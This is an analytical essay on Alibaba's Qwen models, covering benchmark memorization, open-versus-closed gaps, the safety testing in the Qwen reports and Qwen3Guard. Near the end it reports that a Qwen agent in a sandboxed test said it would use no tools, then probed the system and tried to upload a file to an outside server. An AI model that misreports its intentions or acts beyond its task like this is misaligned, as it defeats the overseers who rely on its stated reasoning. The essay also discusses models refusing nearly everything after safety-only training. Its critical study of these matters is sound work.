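Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed the less flattering explanation that the model had memorized benchmark problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It reproduced none in a set of problems published after Qwen2.5. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. When they trained the model on these, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

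The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen many of the MATH problems, since a model could not guess the exact wording of half a test. It is less clear that memorization explains the gains from random rewards. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics, so a habit that helps with one might not help with the other, even if the model had memorized none of the problems.

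Neither study tested how much of Qwen2.5-72B's lead over Llama-3-405B came from questions it had seen in training. But the Qwen team also pre-trained the general models on the Qwen2.5-Math data, so the same doubt applies to them. The 8-point lead on MATH is the least trustworthy result in the Qwen2.5 report.

The Qwen3 report predates both studies, so it doesn't respond to them. Its scores allow a rough check for memorization, because the AIME'25 questions appeared only in February 2025, about two months before the model's release. Qwen3 scores 85.7 on the 2024 questions and 81.5 on the 2025 ones, a drop of 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro drops by 5.3 and xAI's Grok 3 by 6.6, while o1 improves by 4.9. If Qwen3 had relied heavily on memorized 2024 questions, its drop should be unusually large, but it is within the range of the other models' changes.

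### Alibaba's claims for its 2026 models

Since Alibaba moved to launch posts, readers have depended more on the results it selects and on outside tests. Alibaba claimed that Qwen3.8-Max's scores were comparable to those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to ChinaTechNews's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). The company reported that the model beat US models on several coding, engineering and image tests but trailed them on some general reasoning tests. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote, Qwen3.8-Max became the highest-ranked Chinese model for text but stayed behind several Anthropic models. For images it came second, behind a version of Fable 5. The votes support Alibaba's claim more for images than for text.

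Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). In the full results from Alibaba's launch post, Qwen4-Max leads on only four of 16 benchmarks, by PyTorchKR's count. Two US models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and one Chinese model, Kimi K3.1, lead on the other twelve.

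Outside results were available within a day. 一水 (2026) reported in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*, for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the model scored nine points above Qwen3.8-Max but still below the top models on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many benchmarks and combines the results. It ranked sixth for web development on Code Arena, directly behind GPT-6 Astra and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which supports part of Alibaba's coding claim.

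The efficiency gain has better support than the claims about rank. Alibaba reported that the cost per task on its in-house office benchmark fell by 62%, from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67. Artificial Analysis, using different tasks, found that the cost of completing its tests fell by about 67%.

### How far the best open models trail

Several groups have estimated the gap in months by measuring how long open models take to match a closed model's earlier score. The method is the same as in the GPT-4 comparison, except that the target moves as closed models improve. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, a research group, has its own similar index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR.

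Others have looked at narrower sets of tests. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute also measured cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones.

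| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
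| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka's estimate of three months and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity can both be right. A general index averages over many skills, and open models may be further behind in cybersecurity than in most of them. Timing probably matters too, since Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October, a week before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model behind Raschka's figure. Schock (2026), citing The Decoder, reports in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* that the model scored 55 points on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 more than its predecessor and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. Estimates of the gap will be low just after such a release and will grow until the next strong open model appears.

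The difference between public and private benchmarks is more worrying for anyone relying on technical reports, which mostly use public ones. In the LessWrong post, the gap is nearly twice as large on private questions as on public ones. In 2024, Qwen2 similarly beat Llama on public tests but lost on the team's unpublished English questions. Contamination could cause this, as could developers choosing training data that suits well-known tests.

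The estimates also differ on the trend. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Since a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, closed models can handle tasks about $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$ times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but each new closed model can widen the gap again. According to the LessWrong post, by contrast, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1.

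These figures are all for models from Chinese laboratories other than Alibaba. Raschka's is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and AISI's is for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Alibaba's strongest open model, Qwen3.8-Max, scores nine points lower than the closed Qwen4-Max on the Artificial Analysis index. On that index, Alibaba's open models are therefore more than three months behind the best US ones.

The figures are better evidence about China as a whole, because the leading open models are Chinese. Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

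## What the reports say about safety, and what outside tests found

The Qwen Team's four general reports contain hundreds of capability scores but only one table on how often a finished model produces harmful answers. Most of the other safety content describes what the team did in training, without showing whether it worked.

### Safety in the general reports

In 2023, Bai and colleagues used models to find offensive text in the pre-training data, and annotated examples on violence, bias and pornography for post-training. They don't say how many examples they annotated. They also had people rank the chat models' answers, but only to instructions on knowledge, language understanding, creative writing, coding and mathematics, so the ranking can't show whether the safety data helped.

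Yang and colleagues did more for Qwen2. They wrote principles to follow and to avoid, had a language model produce answers that kept to them and answers that broke them, and used both in training. They then used prompts likely to get past a model's safety training to test Qwen2-72B-Instruct, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

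| Topic | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |

The test measures whether a model refuses. It apparently includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues call the test multilingual but don't name the languages or give results for each one. They also leave out the number of prompts, the version of GPT-4, and who or what judged the answers.

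The number of prompts matters because the differences between Qwen2 and GPT-4 are so small. If two models each answer $n$ prompts and give harmful answers at a rate of about $p$, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Each model would have had to answer about 2,300 fraud prompts for the one-point difference between Qwen2 and GPT-4 to exceed two standard errors. The difference on pornography would need more than 27,000 prompts per model, while Qwen2's lead over Mixtral on fraud would need only about 110. The table is therefore fair evidence that Qwen2 was safer than Mixtral on these topics, but weak evidence for the team's claim that it did better than GPT-4. The team also writes that Qwen2 has much room to improve, especially on pornography.

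The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* discusses safety mainly in connection with the reward model used in reinforcement learning. The team labelled that model's training data using six criteria, two of which were harmlessness and debiasing. Harmlessness rules out content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour, and debiasing covers bias about gender, race, nationality and politics, among other things. The report gives safety scores for the reward model but none for the chat models. On Reward Bench, a standard test of reward models, Qwen's scored 92.7 for safety, against 95.1 for the best competitor. The team also found that a higher score on such tests does not necessarily lead to a better chat model, so these figures don't show how safe Qwen2.5 itself is.

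The *Qwen3 Technical Report* contains even less about safety. The team labelled the pre-training text for safety, but the report doesn't explain what they did with text labelled unsafe. The final stage of reinforcement learning covers more than 20 tasks, grouped under five abilities, none of which is safety. The benchmarks for the finished models include a group called "alignment tasks", but these test instruction-following, writing and how much people like the answers, rather than safety.

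None of the four evaluation sections covers deception or dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. Yang and colleagues tested refusals, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for someone who had got around them. That matters more for a model that anyone can download and change.

### Qwen3Guard

The team published its most detailed work on safety in a separate paper, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models, which check users' prompts and a chat model's answers. The generative version checks a whole prompt or answer. The stream version checks each token as the chat model produces it, so a service can stop a harmful answer partway through.

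The Qwen3Guard safety classifier sorts harmful text into nine categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's instructions). It also labels each text safe, unsafe or controversial. Text is controversial if its harm depends on the context or on a service's rules. To find controversial examples, the team split its 1.19 million training samples in half. It trained a stricter and a more lenient model on each half by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples, then ran both on the other half and looked for disagreements. Operators can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

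The team measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The largest version of Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, averages 90.0 on seven English tests of prompts, ahead of 87.0 for the best competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. But the team's average uses whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each test, and an operator can't choose a mode that way. With a single mode throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly behind PolyGuard. The lead on English answers is more solid, since Qwen3Guard averages 83.6 in strict mode alone, against 79.9 for the best competitor, WildGuard.

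Qwen3Guard's largest lead is on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. On the team's own set of 1,412 prompts, 862 of them harmful, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 88.6 in strict mode, while no competitor scores above 48.3. A guard that flagged every prompt would score about 76, so the competitors must be missing many of the prompts that Alibaba counts as harmful. This is partly because they are built around different rules. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guard models including Qwen3Guard, reports that Google's ShieldGemma, for example, covers only sexual, dangerous, hateful and harassing content.

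This category bears on censorship, for which the general reports include no tests. Alibaba defines it as deliberately spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. By that definition, an accurate account of an event that the Chinese government censors would count as safe. The high score shows that the guard's outputs match Alibaba's labels, but not that the labels follow the definition. Alibaba released the guard under the Apache 2.0 licence, so outsiders could check by giving it true and false statements about the same events.

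### The missing test of Qwen3

The Qwen3Guard paper also includes a safety test of a Qwen3 chat model, which the Qwen3 report lacks. The team used the guard to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, to be safer, and tested it before and after on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Because the guard had been used in training, the team graded the model with two other judges, WildGuard and a large Qwen3 model. The table gives the thinking-mode results in percent.

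| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, Qwen3 as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 |
| Rewarded only for safety | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 |

The original model therefore failed more than half the time, as scored by Alibaba's own judge. Most of the prompts are requests for something harmful, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. The flagship may also do better than a model with 4 billion parameters. Still, the figures suggest that the Qwen3 report left out a real weakness.

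Rewarding only safety taught the model to refuse almost everything. The team's solution was a reward that penalizes refusals as well, though less than harmful answers. With $W$ as a separate model's score for helpfulness, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, W) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, W) & \text{if the model refuses} \\ W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

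The best strategy is usually to give a safe answer that is still useful, such as explaining a risk without giving instructions. In thinking mode, this lowered the score on the science test GPQA from 55.9 to 51.2. The measured safety gain also depends on the judge. The two judges' scores for the same final model differ by 14 points, which is another reason to want to know who graded the Qwen2 test.

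### Alibaba's statements on Qwen4-Max

Alibaba addressed more serious risks when it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026. Stan reports that the company said it had kept training data for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve attack skills. Alibaba also said it had added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

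The general reports leave out these dangers, so the statements are a step forward. But Stan's account includes no test results for either measure. A test would be particularly useful for cybersecurity, because a model that can find a flaw to fix it already has part of the skill needed to exploit it. Removing attack data may therefore reduce the danger less than it seems to.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had already given Alibaba Cloud a D− in its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the lowest grade of the eight companies assessed. The index grades companies largely on what they publish about their safety practices, so a low grade partly reflects missing documents and doesn't measure how often the models do harm.

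### The upload attempt that Cohere found

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere was running CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which AI agents do the work of a security analyst. According to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the task was to write a rule that detects malware when it is downloaded to a computer's temporary folder and run.

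Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short placeholder text to a storage area on Alibaba Cloud. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, had no outside connection.

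Cohere found such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought a training quirk was more likely. On 27 October, KIberblick reported that Alibaba had not answered questions from two news outlets.

A training quirk fits the details better than spying. The file contained nothing worth stealing, and a model trained on tasks run on Alibaba's own systems might have learned to save its work to Alibaba's storage. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, because Alibaba has not described that training in enough detail. The normal second run doesn't help decide between the explanations, because at a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour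 at least once.

The practical risk doesn't depend on intent. If the rate were one in 100,000, a company whose agents made a million calls a day would see about ten attempts daily, and some could involve real files. Checking only the model's stated reasoning would have missed this attempt. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as warning that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". That warning is broad, given that it rests on a rare behaviour in one model. Cohere also sells competing models to businesses, and its post, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, includes advice on how businesses can protect themselves.

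### What changes when the weights are open

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an open-weight model, which limits what Alibaba can do about the problem. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face had counted more than three million downloads by the time of Cohere's announcement, and versions derived from the model were also in circulation. Alibaba can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the old one or make anyone switch. With a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, it could change the model on its own servers for every customer at once and block users who misuse it.

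Users can also retrain an open model. Safety training adjusts the same parameters as any other training, so more training can weaken it. Alibaba greatly improved Qwen3-4B's safety scores with about 20,000 training samples, and someone who wanted the opposite result could probably get it with a similar effort. A separate guard model doesn't solve this, because whoever runs the chat model can leave the guard out. Some open models have had no safety training to remove. Alibaba's instruct models rarely wrote the unsafe answers it needed to train Qwen3Guard, so it used base models such as Qwen2.5-72B, which anyone can download.

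Removing dangerous material from the training data should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because a user would have to find the material and train the model on it. Alibaba has announced this kind of filtering for Qwen4-Max, but it is less necessary there because the model is closed and users cannot download and retrain it.

There is also a strong case for openness. The researchers who trained Qwen2.5 with random rewards needed its weights to do so, and their results raised doubts that no Qwen report had mentioned. Cohere could have seen the upload attempt through an API too, but open weights let other testers run exactly the same version for as long as they like and look inside it for a cause. Outsiders also build safety tools from Qwen models, such as PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, and *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, uses Qwen3Guard. Companies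 that run a model on their own machines don't have to send their data to Alibaba, an advantage that Cohere's finding weakens only if those machines can reach the internet freely.

Which of these arguments is stronger depends on what a model can do. Releasing the weights of a model that adds little to what criminals can already do brings most of the benefits at little risk. If a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, though, being unable to recall it could lead to great harm. If the UK's AI Security Institute is right about how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, restrictions on closed models delay the spread of such skills by only four to seven months. To judge how risky a particular Qwen model is, outsiders need the dangerous-capability tests that the general reports don't include.
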